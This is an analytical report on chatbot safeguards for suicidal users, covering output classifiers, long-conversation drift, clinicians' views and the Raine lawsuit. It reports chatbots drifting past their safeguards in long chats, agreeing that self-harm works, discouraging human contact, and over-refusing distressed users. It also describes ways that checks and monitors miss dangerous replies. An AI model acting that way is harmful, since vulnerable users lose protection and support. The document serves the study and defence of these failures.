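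This default is meant to be fail-safe, but it helps only when the system detects that its age estimate is uncertain. If the prediction model classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence, the teenager gets the adult rules and has little reason to report the error. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. A wrong estimate should not by itself release method information, because the root rule applies at every age, but it can remove the extra protections and the warning to a parent.

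Anthropic limits Claude.ai to adults and requires users to confirm that they are at least 18. If someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025, the company was also developing a classifier for less direct signs of age. A minor who doesn't reveal their age, directly or indirectly, would be treated as an adult.

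A separate model can judge context instead of the main model. OpenAI does this for age prediction, using a model that draws partly on behaviour over time. A single persuasive message is therefore less likely to change the age prediction than to change the main model's next reply.

### When the conversation has influenced the judge

The main weakness of the developers' position is that the conversation also influences the model judging it. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intentions, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that breaks its safeguards. This can happen without the user trying to deceive the model. Weeks of confiding in a chatbot can supply the same kind of background that made the grieving father's question seem safe to answer, even as the person becomes more likely to attempt suicide.

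Developers reply that the main model is not the only protection. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, an approach it calls "defense in depth", so that one can catch what another misses. Besides using output classifiers, ChatGPT prompts people to take breaks during very long sessions. In October 2025, OpenAI was also directing the sensitive parts of conversations to models it considered better at handling distress. The main model may be improving too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the broader context.

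The layers help less when they fail on the same replies. Suppose the main model gives method information in one of every 1,000 high-risk conversations, and an output classifier misses one in ten replies containing it. If the failures are unrelated, method information reaches the user in one of every 10,000 conversations. But a model that has drifted over a long conversation might give the details in gentle, indirect language, which the classifier might also miss. If the classifier missed every reply containing method information, the rate would still be one in 1,000.

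Developers who argue for layers are also closer to the Raines' position, because one of those layers is the kind of check the Raines are demanding. These developers can still argue that the check should be a last resort, with a threshold that the father and the novelist would rarely reach.

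## The case for refusing details but keeping the person talking

When an output check withholds a reply, the system has to show the user something else. Many suicide-prevention clinicians care about that replacement as much as about the block. Like the Raines, they want chatbots to withhold method information from everyone, but they also want the chatbot to keep talking with the person until a human can take over.

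In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. On methods, she said chatbots "must block that path, every time". But she also wants chatbots to offer people in acute crisis help getting through the next ten minutes. A chatbot could connect the person to 988 and suggest ways to calm down during the call.

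### Why clinicians stay in contact

Whiteside and other specialists wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies that most suicidal crises are brief. During a crisis, Whiteside says, a person's attention narrows until suicide looks like the only way to stop the pain, but the urge may be much weaker a few hours later. Withholding method information and keeping the person company can both help them get through those hours.

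Clinicians and trained volunteers use the time to bring in other people. Question, Persuade, Refer, a training programme for the general public, teaches people to ask openly about suicide, encourage the person to accept help and connect them with someone who can give it. A clinician may also help the person write a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. They also describe the "warm handoff", in which a clinician connects the patient directly with the next source of care. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, this was more effective than an electronic referral. Some services later send "caring contacts", short messages to show that someone is still thinking of the person.

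These practices developed between people, and a chatbot may not provide the same benefit. Some users say it does. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes an essay by an anonymous software engineer who showed ChatGPT her suicide note and believes its reply saved her life. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, and 42 were satisfied with the conversation they remembered best. But only four had been actively suicidal at the time, and the survey could not include anyone who died.

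### How one model responded as risk signals mounted

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025; final version July 2026) tested whether a model keeps talking with the user as clinicians recommend. They start from research suggesting that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, so there is little clinical reason for a model to avoid the subject.

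They used a codebook, a list of behaviours to look for in each reply, that four licensed mental health professionals had written for an earlier study. A good reply names the danger, shows empathy, encourages the person to seek support, gives a specific resource such as a helpline, and invites the person to keep talking. Clinicians in the earlier study applied the list fairly consistently, with agreement averaging 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

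The researchers then took seven risk factors for suicide from a large review, including hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and an earlier suicide attempt. They invented five clients and gave each one seven statements, one per risk factor, in random order. Forty-three therapists and trainees put the statements into their own words and sent them one at a time to OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. After each reply, they marked which of the five behaviours it contained, for a total of 829 marked replies.

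OLMo almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to say more. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came in the first message. Over the same seven messages, the model became more likely to tell clients that they were at risk.

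Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal, which is a strong word for not inviting the client to continue, since the client could still have typed another message. The design also cannot separate the effects of risk and conversation length, because every message added one new risk factor. The therapists had instructions not to adjust their messages to OLMo's replies, so OLMo was responding to someone who ignored what it said.

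One open model's result shows that the problem can occur and that other models need testing for it, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in 17 current chatbots. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then repeatedly declined outside help. Fourteen of the chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies at that stage. In some of the scripted refusals, the user said they would rather talk to the chatbot, which probably encouraged such offers. Even so, OLMo's reluctance does not seem typical of the chatbots people use now.

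### Refusing harmful help and refusing to engage

A model can refuse to give method information and still respond to the person's distress. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk and Refusal* that models often fail to make this distinction. Someone who writes about wanting to die may not have asked for anything dangerous, but their message uses many of the same words as a request that a model should refuse.

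They gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each model answered the posts under four conditions:

- with the post alone
- with labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content of the post
- with a protocol, developed with clinicians, on how to respond
- with both the labels and the protocol

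The protocol instructed the model to acknowledge what the person had said, check on their immediate safety and help them reach support. A separate AI model then judged whether each reply had refused to engage, and another checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

When given only the post, most models almost never refused. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% to 19% of the time. Problems were much more common than refusals. On posts from SuicideWatch, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one problem, depending on the model.

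Labels made the models more willing to engage but did not reliably improve their replies. On the SuicideWatch posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got worse on those posts, and none clearly improved. When the researchers suppressed refusal inside Phi and Llama, problems became more common in five of six comparisons. If a developer responds to complaints about cold refusals only by making a model refuse less, the model could therefore become more dangerous.

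The protocol reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With the protocol and the labels together, only 2% to 3% of replies to the SuicideWatch posts had a problem. Some of this improvement may reflect how the researchers measured it, because several of them had also developed the checklist. The checklist counts ignoring distress as a problem, and the protocol instructs models to acknowledge distress, so replies that follow the protocol will tend to score well. The test used single posts, so it does not show whether the protocol would keep working over a long conversation.

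Goel and colleagues accept that a model may need to firmly refuse a request for self-harm instructions, but they see no reason to extend that refusal to everything else the person has said.

### What the user sees after a block

A hard block can refuse the details without ending the conversation only if the company plans what comes next. The simplest replacement for a withheld reply is a fixed refusal, a sentence the company has written in advance. It is a good fail-safe because it cannot contain method information and still works if the main model fails.

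A refusal can also hurt the user. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, either mental health professionals or people who used AI for support, and interviewed 16 of them. One user said she felt ashamed when told she had raised something inappropriate, and preferred messages that attributed the refusal to the system's limits. But she also liked being able to recognise a blunt refusal, whereas a gentle change of subject left her unsure what had happened. The survey ratings were milder than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users gave example refusals an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, even though most of the examples came from online complaints.

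A company can add a helpline to the fixed refusal so the person at least has somewhere to turn. One professional warned Tang and colleagues that a crisis number alone could feel as if the AI was "hanging up on them". The professionals generally supported referrals anyway, because they thought an unpredictable AI reply was riskier.

The wording around the crisis line number seems to matter. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support to rank six replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The reply that acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources ranked first, ahead of one that gave the resources immediately. A company could write that whole reply in advance, including the acknowledgment.

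People may like a message without acting on it. In the same survey, participants whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support were not detectably more likely to say they had contacted a professional afterwards. Those whose chatbots had suggested a friend or relative were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, but the survey relied on recollection and cannot show that the suggestion was the cause. One participant feared that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. A conversation might address that fear in a way that a helpline number does not.

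A third design would let the main model write a new supportive reply. After the output check withheld a draft, the system would delete it from the context so that the model could not build on it, then tell the model to respond to the person's distress without returning to the request. The check would also examine the new reply. If that reply failed or took too long, the user would see the fixed message and the helpline.

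Rewriting a reply creates a second chance for method information to reach the user. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 rewritten replies still contain some, and that the check misses one in ten of those. Five users would receive method information, whereas a fixed message would give it to none. A company would have to believe that the warmer reply helps the other 995 users enough to justify this, or make rewrites containing method information much rarer.

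The clinician-developed protocol suggests that good instructions could improve the reply a model rewrites after a check withholds suicide-method information. Safe completion trains a model to write a similar reply without a separate block. But neither study tested replies rewritten after a check.

The last option is to end the conversation, as the Raines want ChatGPT to do automatically. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt end can leave a distressed person isolated and may increase the danger it was meant to prevent. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and none of these studies followed people after a chatbot cut them off.

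Researchers have measured what people think of refusals and referrals and how a judge rates supportive replies, but they know much less about what people do next. Nepal and colleagues write that no one has tested which forms of continued engagement best help people seek support. Until someone compares these designs, the safest default is a fixed message that acknowledges the person and gives a helpline, because it carries no risk of a second leak and resembles the reply that people in the survey ranked first.

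### The reply from supporters of automatic ending

Supporters of ending conversations automatically say that continued talk did the harm. Going by the Raines' account of Adam's months with ChatGPT, a warm reply at each dangerous moment might only have given him another reason to confide in it instead of his parents. Ending the conversation might have prevented that, though only until he started a new one.

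Other evidence gives this worry some support. Saltz and Leibowicz report a November 2025 assessment by the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that follow-up questions and uncritical agreement encouraged teenagers to stay with a chatbot even in an acute crisis. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on AI more, though the correlation was weak (0.24). Two-thirds of participants with recent active suicidal thoughts, and 44% of the others, said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. But people who used AI more often were no more likely to report these chatbot responses, which suggests that the amount of talk does not fully explain them.

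The 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested often kept users talking in ways that clinicians would not recommend. Those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When chatbots did urge the user to seek help, they asked what was making that difficult in only 2% of replies. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as "bridges" to other people, and to push harder towards human contact as distress rises. Keeping someone talking without mentioning anyone else falls well short of the clinical practice that is supposed to justify it.

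People at the highest risk may be the least receptive to being pushed harder toward crisis resources or a human. Survey participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered such help to replies that kept the conversation going, while those with two or more signs of serious risk had almost no preference. Supporters of ending the conversation could take this as a sign that people at risk have become too attached to the chatbot. Clinicians could reply that these people are the most likely to feel abandoned if the chatbot cuts them off.

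Clinicians are also thinking of a crisis that may pass within hours, while the Raines are thinking of months of daily conversation. A company could let its chatbot keep talking with someone through the crisis and still limit how many hours that person spends with it in the following weeks.

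## Does a separate check hold when the conversation is long?

A chatbot talking with someone in crisis must withhold method information throughout the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its models may fail to do this because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company gave no figures and did not explain the cause. The cause matters because better training might fix some kinds of degradation but not others.

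### Why trained refusal weakens

The best-supported explanation is that developers train models mainly on short exchanges. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with instructions given either all in one message or bit by bit by a simulated user. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came bit by bit. The models' ability fell a little and their reliability fell much more, and they tended not to recover after a mistake.

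Later work suggests that training can close most of this gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained a copy of a model that received information over several turns to behave like a copy that received it all at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. These models were small, but Chen and colleagues note that even the most advanced models show the gap. The result suggests that the models already had the ability and needed training to use it over several turns.

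Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models remain capable but misread what users want. The two explanations are compatible, because a model trained on short exchanges may never have learned to revise its first guess about a user's purpose.

All three papers measured how well models complete tasks, not how reliably they refuse. The findings may still apply to refusal, because someone can reveal suicidal intent bit by bit over weeks, and a model that is poor at combining information given this way could miss the danger.

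Models may also refuse less reliably because they tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and after two hundred agreeable replies the most plausible next reply is another agreeable one. Anthropic found that newer Claude models struggled to continue conversations that older models had handled badly, which fits this explanation. Consistency should also help a model keep refusing once it has refused, but Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn".

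A long conversation can also make a model stricter. In the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. The model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had added up to.

Dilution of early instructions is the explanation with the least evidence. If a system prompt is 2,000 words long and each exchange adds 300, it makes up 40% of the context after ten exchanges and about 0.2% after 3,000, assuming the model can still read that much. But its influence need not fall in proportion, and Anthropic's results suggest that early instructions can remain effective for some time. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and throughout 94% with the one used on Claude.ai.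 Dilution also poorly explains why trained refusal itself weakens, because the model learned to refuse in training rather than from text in the context.

Some of the apparent weakening may come simply from the number of replies. Suppose a model gives method information in one of every 1,000 replies to a user at high risk, and that this rate never changes. The chance of at least one such reply is about 1% over ten exchanges, 26% over 300 and 95% over 3,000. Even if training prevented any degradation, a model with this rate would still give method information at least once in most very long conversations.

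### Keeping conversations short

In February 2023, Microsoft limited sessions with its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges, and each user to 50 exchanges a day, after users published strange and hostile replies from long conversations. The company said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Within days it began to relax the limits.

A cap this short would probably have prevented much of the weakening that OpenAI describes. It would also cut off someone in crisis after a few minutes, which many clinicians oppose, and interrupt people doing harmless things such as planning a holiday. A new session doesn't always start fresh either, since a memory feature may bring back some of the old context.

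OpenAI's reminders to take a break are gentler, but users can ignore them. The company has also changed which model replies. According to an October 2025 document, OpenAI had been sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For people who had chosen a faster model, it planned to use GPT-5 Instant instead, so that help would come sooner. The replacement may handle distress better, but if it reads the same long conversation, it can be influenced in the same way.

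A newer measure depends on what people say rather than on the length of the conversation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person. The Raines want conversations about suicide methods to end automatically in a similar way, but OpenAI's plan covers danger to others.

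### Building a check that reads only the reply

An independent check lets the conversation continue while controlling what the user receives from it, for example when the main model has drafted a reply after weeks of conversation with someone in despair.

A separate model scores each draft reply, starting fresh every time. If the main model reviewed its own draft instead, it would do so with the whole conversation in its context, including whatever led it to write something dangerous.

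The separate check receives only the main model's draft, without the user's messages, the system prompt, any stored memories, or the main model's reasoning for why the answer is acceptable. If a user has spent an hour explaining that she is a nurse, that information reaches the check only if the draft mentions it.

Ordinary program code then compares the score with a fixed threshold, the same for every user and every stage of the conversation. The scoring also has to be repeatable. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a language model that wrote its verdict that way might pass a draft one time and block it the next. A classifier that calculates the score without randomness avoids this.

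The system holds back the text until the draft passes. It has to hold back and check everything the user could read, see or hear, because some products show more than the reply, such as a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic found that in a small number of tests, including some on child safety, these summaries contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out. A check that scored only the final answer would have missed that material.

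The program should withhold the AI's answer unless the check returns a passing score. If the check crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable, the user should get a fixed message with a helpline number. Microsoft's default in these cases is to let the answer through.

The fail-safe version has a commercial drawback. Every reply goes through the check, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so an outage stops the chatbot for everyone. Spare copies of the check would make this less likely. Running the check only on conversations that look risky would limit the damage from an outage and save money, but if that selection depended on what the user had said, the user's messages could in effect switch the block off.

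Finally, neither the main model nor the user can disable the check. The main model has no command to skip it, the user has no setting to turn it off, and text in the system prompt doesn't affect it. Some company staff must still be able to repair and update it. An outside auditor with access to a record of every change could tell whether they had weakened it.

### Delay and computing

Checking a whole reply before showing it makes a chatbot feel slower. Users normally start reading almost at once, but if the main model writes 60 words a second, the first word of a 240-word reply would appear only after four seconds plus the time needed for scoring. People who use reasoning models already wait longer than that for some answers. In a spoken conversation, though, a four-second silence after every remark would be awkward, especially for someone who had just admitted wanting to die.

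The system can shorten the wait by checking and releasing the reply in pieces. With pieces of 30 words, the first could appear after about half a second plus scoring time. But a piece may pass before later words reveal where the reply is heading. Scoring each new piece together with everything before it helps, but the system cannot take back words the user has already read. This scoring also takes more computing. If the check starts again from the beginning for each of eight pieces, it reads 36 pieces' worth of text instead of eight. Software that stores its earlier calculations avoids most of this repetition.

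Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, presented in January 2025, give an idea of how much a separate check adds to refusals and computing in a real system. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical weapons, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier screened the user's input. Another scored the reply as the main model wrote it and could stop it partway through. An early prototype blocked too many harmless requests. The improved version increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computing.

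Those figures don't apply directly to suicide-method information. Ordinary conversations mention death and despair far more often than chemical weapons, so false alarms could be more common. But a check that reads only the reply needs less computing than one that also screens the input, and the computing needed per reply stays about the same as the conversation grows. A check that reread the whole conversation would process about 900,000 words after 3,000 exchanges of 300 words each.

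### The same verdict at turn 3 and turn 3,000

The main argument for this design is that the check gives the same reply the same score at turn 3,000 as at turn 3, so the length of the conversation cannot change whether that reply exceeds the threshold. Trained refusal does not guarantee this consistency, because the main model's replies depend on the earlier conversation.

The argument can be put more exactly. Let *x* be a possible reply, *s*(*x*) the check's score for it, *t* the threshold and *h* the conversation so far. The probability that the main model's next reply gives the user method information is

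*P*(leak | *h*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*)

where the sum covers every reply *x* that contains method information and has a score *s*(*x*) below *t*. The conversation *h* does not affect which replies belong in that sum. It does affect *P*(*x* | *h*), the probability that the main model writes each of them. In other words, the gaps in the check stay where they are, but a long conversation can make the main model more likely to write a reply that falls into one.

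The guarantee also applies to only one version of the check. A conversation that lasts for months may span several updates, and a new version could pass a reply that the old one blocked. The company can limit this risk by running each new version on a stored set of replies that the old one blocked and investigating any that the new one passes.

A more serious limit is that long conversations may produce replies unlike any in the check's training data. After weeks of conversation, the main model may use the user's phrases and leave out things that earlier messages already made clear. If the check was trained mostly on direct answers to single questions, it may give such a reply a low score. The check's consistency would not help, because it would give that reply the same low score every time.

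Classifiers sometimes miss signs of danger in emotional conversations. *MindGuard* (2026), a paper on classifiers built for mental health support, gives an example of a message showing a risk that general-purpose safeguards such as Llama Guard 3 missed but a classifier trained for such conversations caught. That classifier scores users' messages using the earlier conversation as context, so the example is little evidence about checks that read only replies. Still, it suggests that a company should train its check on the kind of conversation where it will be used.

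A company could train the check on replies from long conversations, with strict protection for the people in them, or on similar replies generated by models. Either would help the check recognise method information in an unfamiliar style. However, some replies look harmless without the earlier messages, and no amount of training would let a check recognise those from the reply alone.

### When the model and the check fail together

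Suppose the main model writes method information in 3% of hard cases, and the check misses 2% of replies containing it. If the two failures are independent, the user receives method information in 6 of every 10,000 hard cases (0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006). Without the check, the user would receive it in 300.

The 3% is invented but not unreasonable. OpenAI reported in an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card that its updated model scored 0.933 on difficult cases involving self-harm intent, up from 0.874 for the August version. About 7% of the updated model's replies therefore still fell short of the company's policy, though not necessarily by giving method information. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent ordinary use.

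The 2% needs more care, because the check never has to deal with a typical sample of dangerous replies. It has to deal with the ones that the main model failed to avoid. The correct calculation is

*P*(leak) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(check misses, given that the model failed)

If the check misses 30% of those particular replies, the leak rate is 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9%. That is 90 leaks in every 10,000 hard cases, fifteen times as many as before.

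The same check can miss 2% of replies containing method information in a test and 30% in real use, because the mix of replies differs. For example, a test might include 1,000 such replies. The check misses five of the 950 that state the information plainly and 15 of the 50 that convey it indirectly, so its overall miss rate is 2%. In real use, trained refusal prevents nearly all of the plain replies. If only indirect ones remain, the check misses 30% of them.

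This can happen even if different companies build the main model and the check, since some dangerous replies are hard for any system to recognise. Shared training data makes it more likely. If a company uses the same labelled examples to teach its main model what to refuse and its check what to block, both will probably miss any kind of dangerous answer that the labellers overlooked or that the examples left out. Examples generated by a model from the same family as the main model carry a similar risk, because they may leave out the kinds of answer that the main model fails to recognise as dangerous.

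A company can reduce the overlap by building the check on a different underlying model, having a separate group of clinicians write and label its examples, and giving it extra training on the main model's actual failures. Most importantly, the company should measure the check's miss rate on replies that have already got past trained refusal. These replies are rare, so it is hard to collect enough of them, which limits what a company can prove about its block.

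Over a very long conversation, the overlap can decide whether a block is any use. Take the earlier example, in which the main model gives method information in one of every 1,000 replies:

| Safeguard | Chance of at least one leak in 3,000 exchanges |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal alone | 95% |
| With a check that misses 30% of the model's failures | 59% |
| With a check that misses 2% of the model's failures | 6% |

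These figures assume that every reply carries the same risk, which is not true of real conversations. They still show why a check that runs on every turn may not protect someone over several months. The weaker check stops 70% of dangerous replies, but a user who talks to the chatbot for long enough will probably receive one that it misses.

### What companies block now

OpenAI has an output check that covers self-harm, and in August 2025 it was adjusting the thresholds because the classifier had underestimated the severity of some content. Lowering a threshold catches replies that scored just below it. It does little for replies that scored near zero, because a threshold low enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless conversation, so catching them requires retraining the classifier.

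This block is the kind of safeguard the Raines demand, but outsiders cannot tell whether it meets their demand because OpenAI has not published how often it misses method information, whether it reads only the reply, or what happens when it fails.

The Fable 5 system card lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that would speed up the development of advanced AI. It does not list one for self-harm, although Anthropic may use safeguards that the card does not describe. When one of the listed classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. For outside developers, the service blocks the request by default.

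The same card reports that Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic, changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these problems. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 58% of simulated conversations without the prompt and in 96% with it.

The problems that reviewers found partly justify this choice. The model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and introduced diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. It also sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, about as often as an earlier model had. A block on method information would have missed most of this, and withholding whole replies would have been a crude way to correct a supportive model's wording. Instructions suit these problems better, though they worked less well on the replies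 that agreed self-harm was effective.

The main model can follow the system prompt less closely as a conversation develops, so the prompt does not replace a hard block. The prompt also protects only people who use Anthropic's own product. Developers who build on the model have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar safeguards.

Anthropic could also defend the difference by pointing out that help with a biological weapon might contribute to thousands of deaths, while a reply about suicide methods endangers one person at a time. This is a strong reason to start with biology, but not to stop there, because conversations about suicide are far more common and the possible harm in each is just as irreversible.

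A better argument is that an older model can probably provide suicide-method information about as well as a newer one, so having the older model answer would achieve little. In biology and cybersecurity, switching removes some of the danger because Fable 5 is more capable than its predecessors. This argument doesn't apply to withholding the reply and showing a fixed message.

False alarms may be another reason, since a block on self-harm content could interrupt someone who badly needs to talk. Yet Anthropic has accepted many false alarms elsewhere. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the new safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. They sometimes caught harmless requests, though on average they acted in less than 5% of sessions. Two months later, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it announced changes that reduced biology-related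 switches to the older model by about 85% in testing. Many of the people affected had been asking everyday questions about symptoms or lab results.

That history supports both sides. It shows that a broad filter can inconvenience many people who have done nothing wrong, and in a conversation about suicide the harm could be worse than inconvenience. It also shows that a company can release a strict check and then make it more precise. A block limited to method information should interrupt fewer supportive conversations than one triggered by any mention of self-harm.

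Anthropic could also argue that its models rarely need such a block, but its test results support this better for single messages than for conversations of several turns. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to every request made in a single message in the company's tests on suicide and self-harm, and it did so 99.3% of the time without the system prompt. The 94% score over several turns with the system prompt has a margin of error of seven percentage points, and a failure in that test can mean poor wording rather than method information. Anthropic says that the model still needs to improve at sustaining its judgements over a long conversation. The company ran these tests without its additional production safeguards, so they show where an output check might help most, but not how often the finished product fails.

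The newest models follow the same pattern. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic says that strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology make Fable 5.2 suitable for general release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs from Fable only in having looser safeguards, mainly in those two fields. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that it guards against cyber abuse of GPT-6 Astra by combining trained refusals, separate classifiers and later detection of misuse.

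Both companies can therefore run a separate check, and OpenAI already does so for self-harm. Anthropic's published reasons cover why it used the system prompt to fix the wording of supportive replies, but not why it should rely on the main model to withhold suicide-method information after weeks of conversation when it can stop a reply about biology partway through.

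## Can a check that ignores the conversation recognise the danger?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to end his life and has an errand to run first. Forty messages later, he asks what time a shop closes. The reply, "It closes at nine", is method information here because it would help him carry out his plan. A check that reads only the reply has no basis for withholding it, since the same words would be harmless in almost any other conversation.

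The check fails here because it receives nothing the man writes. He therefore cannot weaken it by persisting, but it also misses his stated plan. If the company gave the check the whole conversation, it would receive the plan along with everything else he had written, including any assurance that he had changed his mind.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used an automated grader to assess a model's replies. The grader received a description of the user's situation but not the conversation history, so that the model's earlier behaviour would not influence the grade for its current reply. A company running a live chatbot has no such description and would have to extract one from the conversation.

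### How much the earlier messages matter

Nobody knows how often a dangerous reply looks harmless on its own. The evidence is better that signs of a user's danger can be spread over many messages. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested whether language models could assess suicide risk in Chinese group chats from only the first part of each chat. The models identified irrelevant chats early, but identified most cases involving a suicide attempt only after most of the conversation. The chats were between people, and the models judged a person's risk rather than a chatbot's reply.

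*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) evaluated five models' replies to 2,046 single messages, without any conversation history. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Some of those messages might have been clearer in their original conversations, but the test could not measure that.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the problem more exactly. Let *g* be a risk score for one exchange on its own, and *G* a score for the same exchange given everything before it. A conversation is difficult if it is harmful as a whole and *g* stays below its threshold at every turn, but *G* reaches its own threshold at least once. The question about the shop fits this definition. To catch it with *g*, a company would have to set the threshold so low that the chatbot refused to give anyone opening hours.

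A check with little context could assume the worst when it is unsure. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built one that reads a single message and its reply. If it cannot determine the subject of the conversation, it treats it as self-harm. The researchers tested the check on 500 borderline health prompts that most of a panel of safety classifiers had rated harmless. After they revised the rules and the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. They attributed the increase mainly to the new instructions, which produced more unusable answers, and to the cautious default. After seeing these figures, the two clinicians who had settled the rules kept the default.

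### The scores alleged in the Raine complaint

In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The final image, sent on the day he died, scored 0%. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

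The figures were already in the original complaint (Hendrix, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the teen's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

If the alleged scores are right, a block based on them would have acted as follows:

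| Score needed to block | Flagged messages caught | Share of the 377 | Final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% | Missed |
| Above 50% | 181 | 48% | Missed |
| Any score that produced a flag | 377 | 100% | Missed |

The last row looks better than it is because it leaves out any worrying messages that the system never flagged, and there may have been many. The summary from the family's side implies about 350 chats a week with self-harm language in April. According to the complaint, the system raised just over 20 flags a week that month. The two sources may define a chat and a message differently, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, the system flagged fewer than one in ten.

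The lawyers also cite OpenAI's documentation as saying that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects rare content. If two in every thousand messages concern self-harm, a program that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

These scores measure self-harm content in general, not requests for methods. *MindGuard* argues that general-purpose safety classifiers mostly detect whether a sensitive topic is present, so a message about despair might score above 90% while a calmly worded practical question scores much lower. A hard block may therefore need to let some of the 23 highest-scoring messages through. The total also doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's replies, and an output check would score only the replies.

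The 0% score for the final image looks more like an ordinary miss by an image classifier than strong evidence for using context, because by the complaint's description, the danger was visible in the image without any history. The score also does not show whether a check that read only replies would have blocked ChatGPT's answer to the image, since that check would have scored the answer instead of the image.

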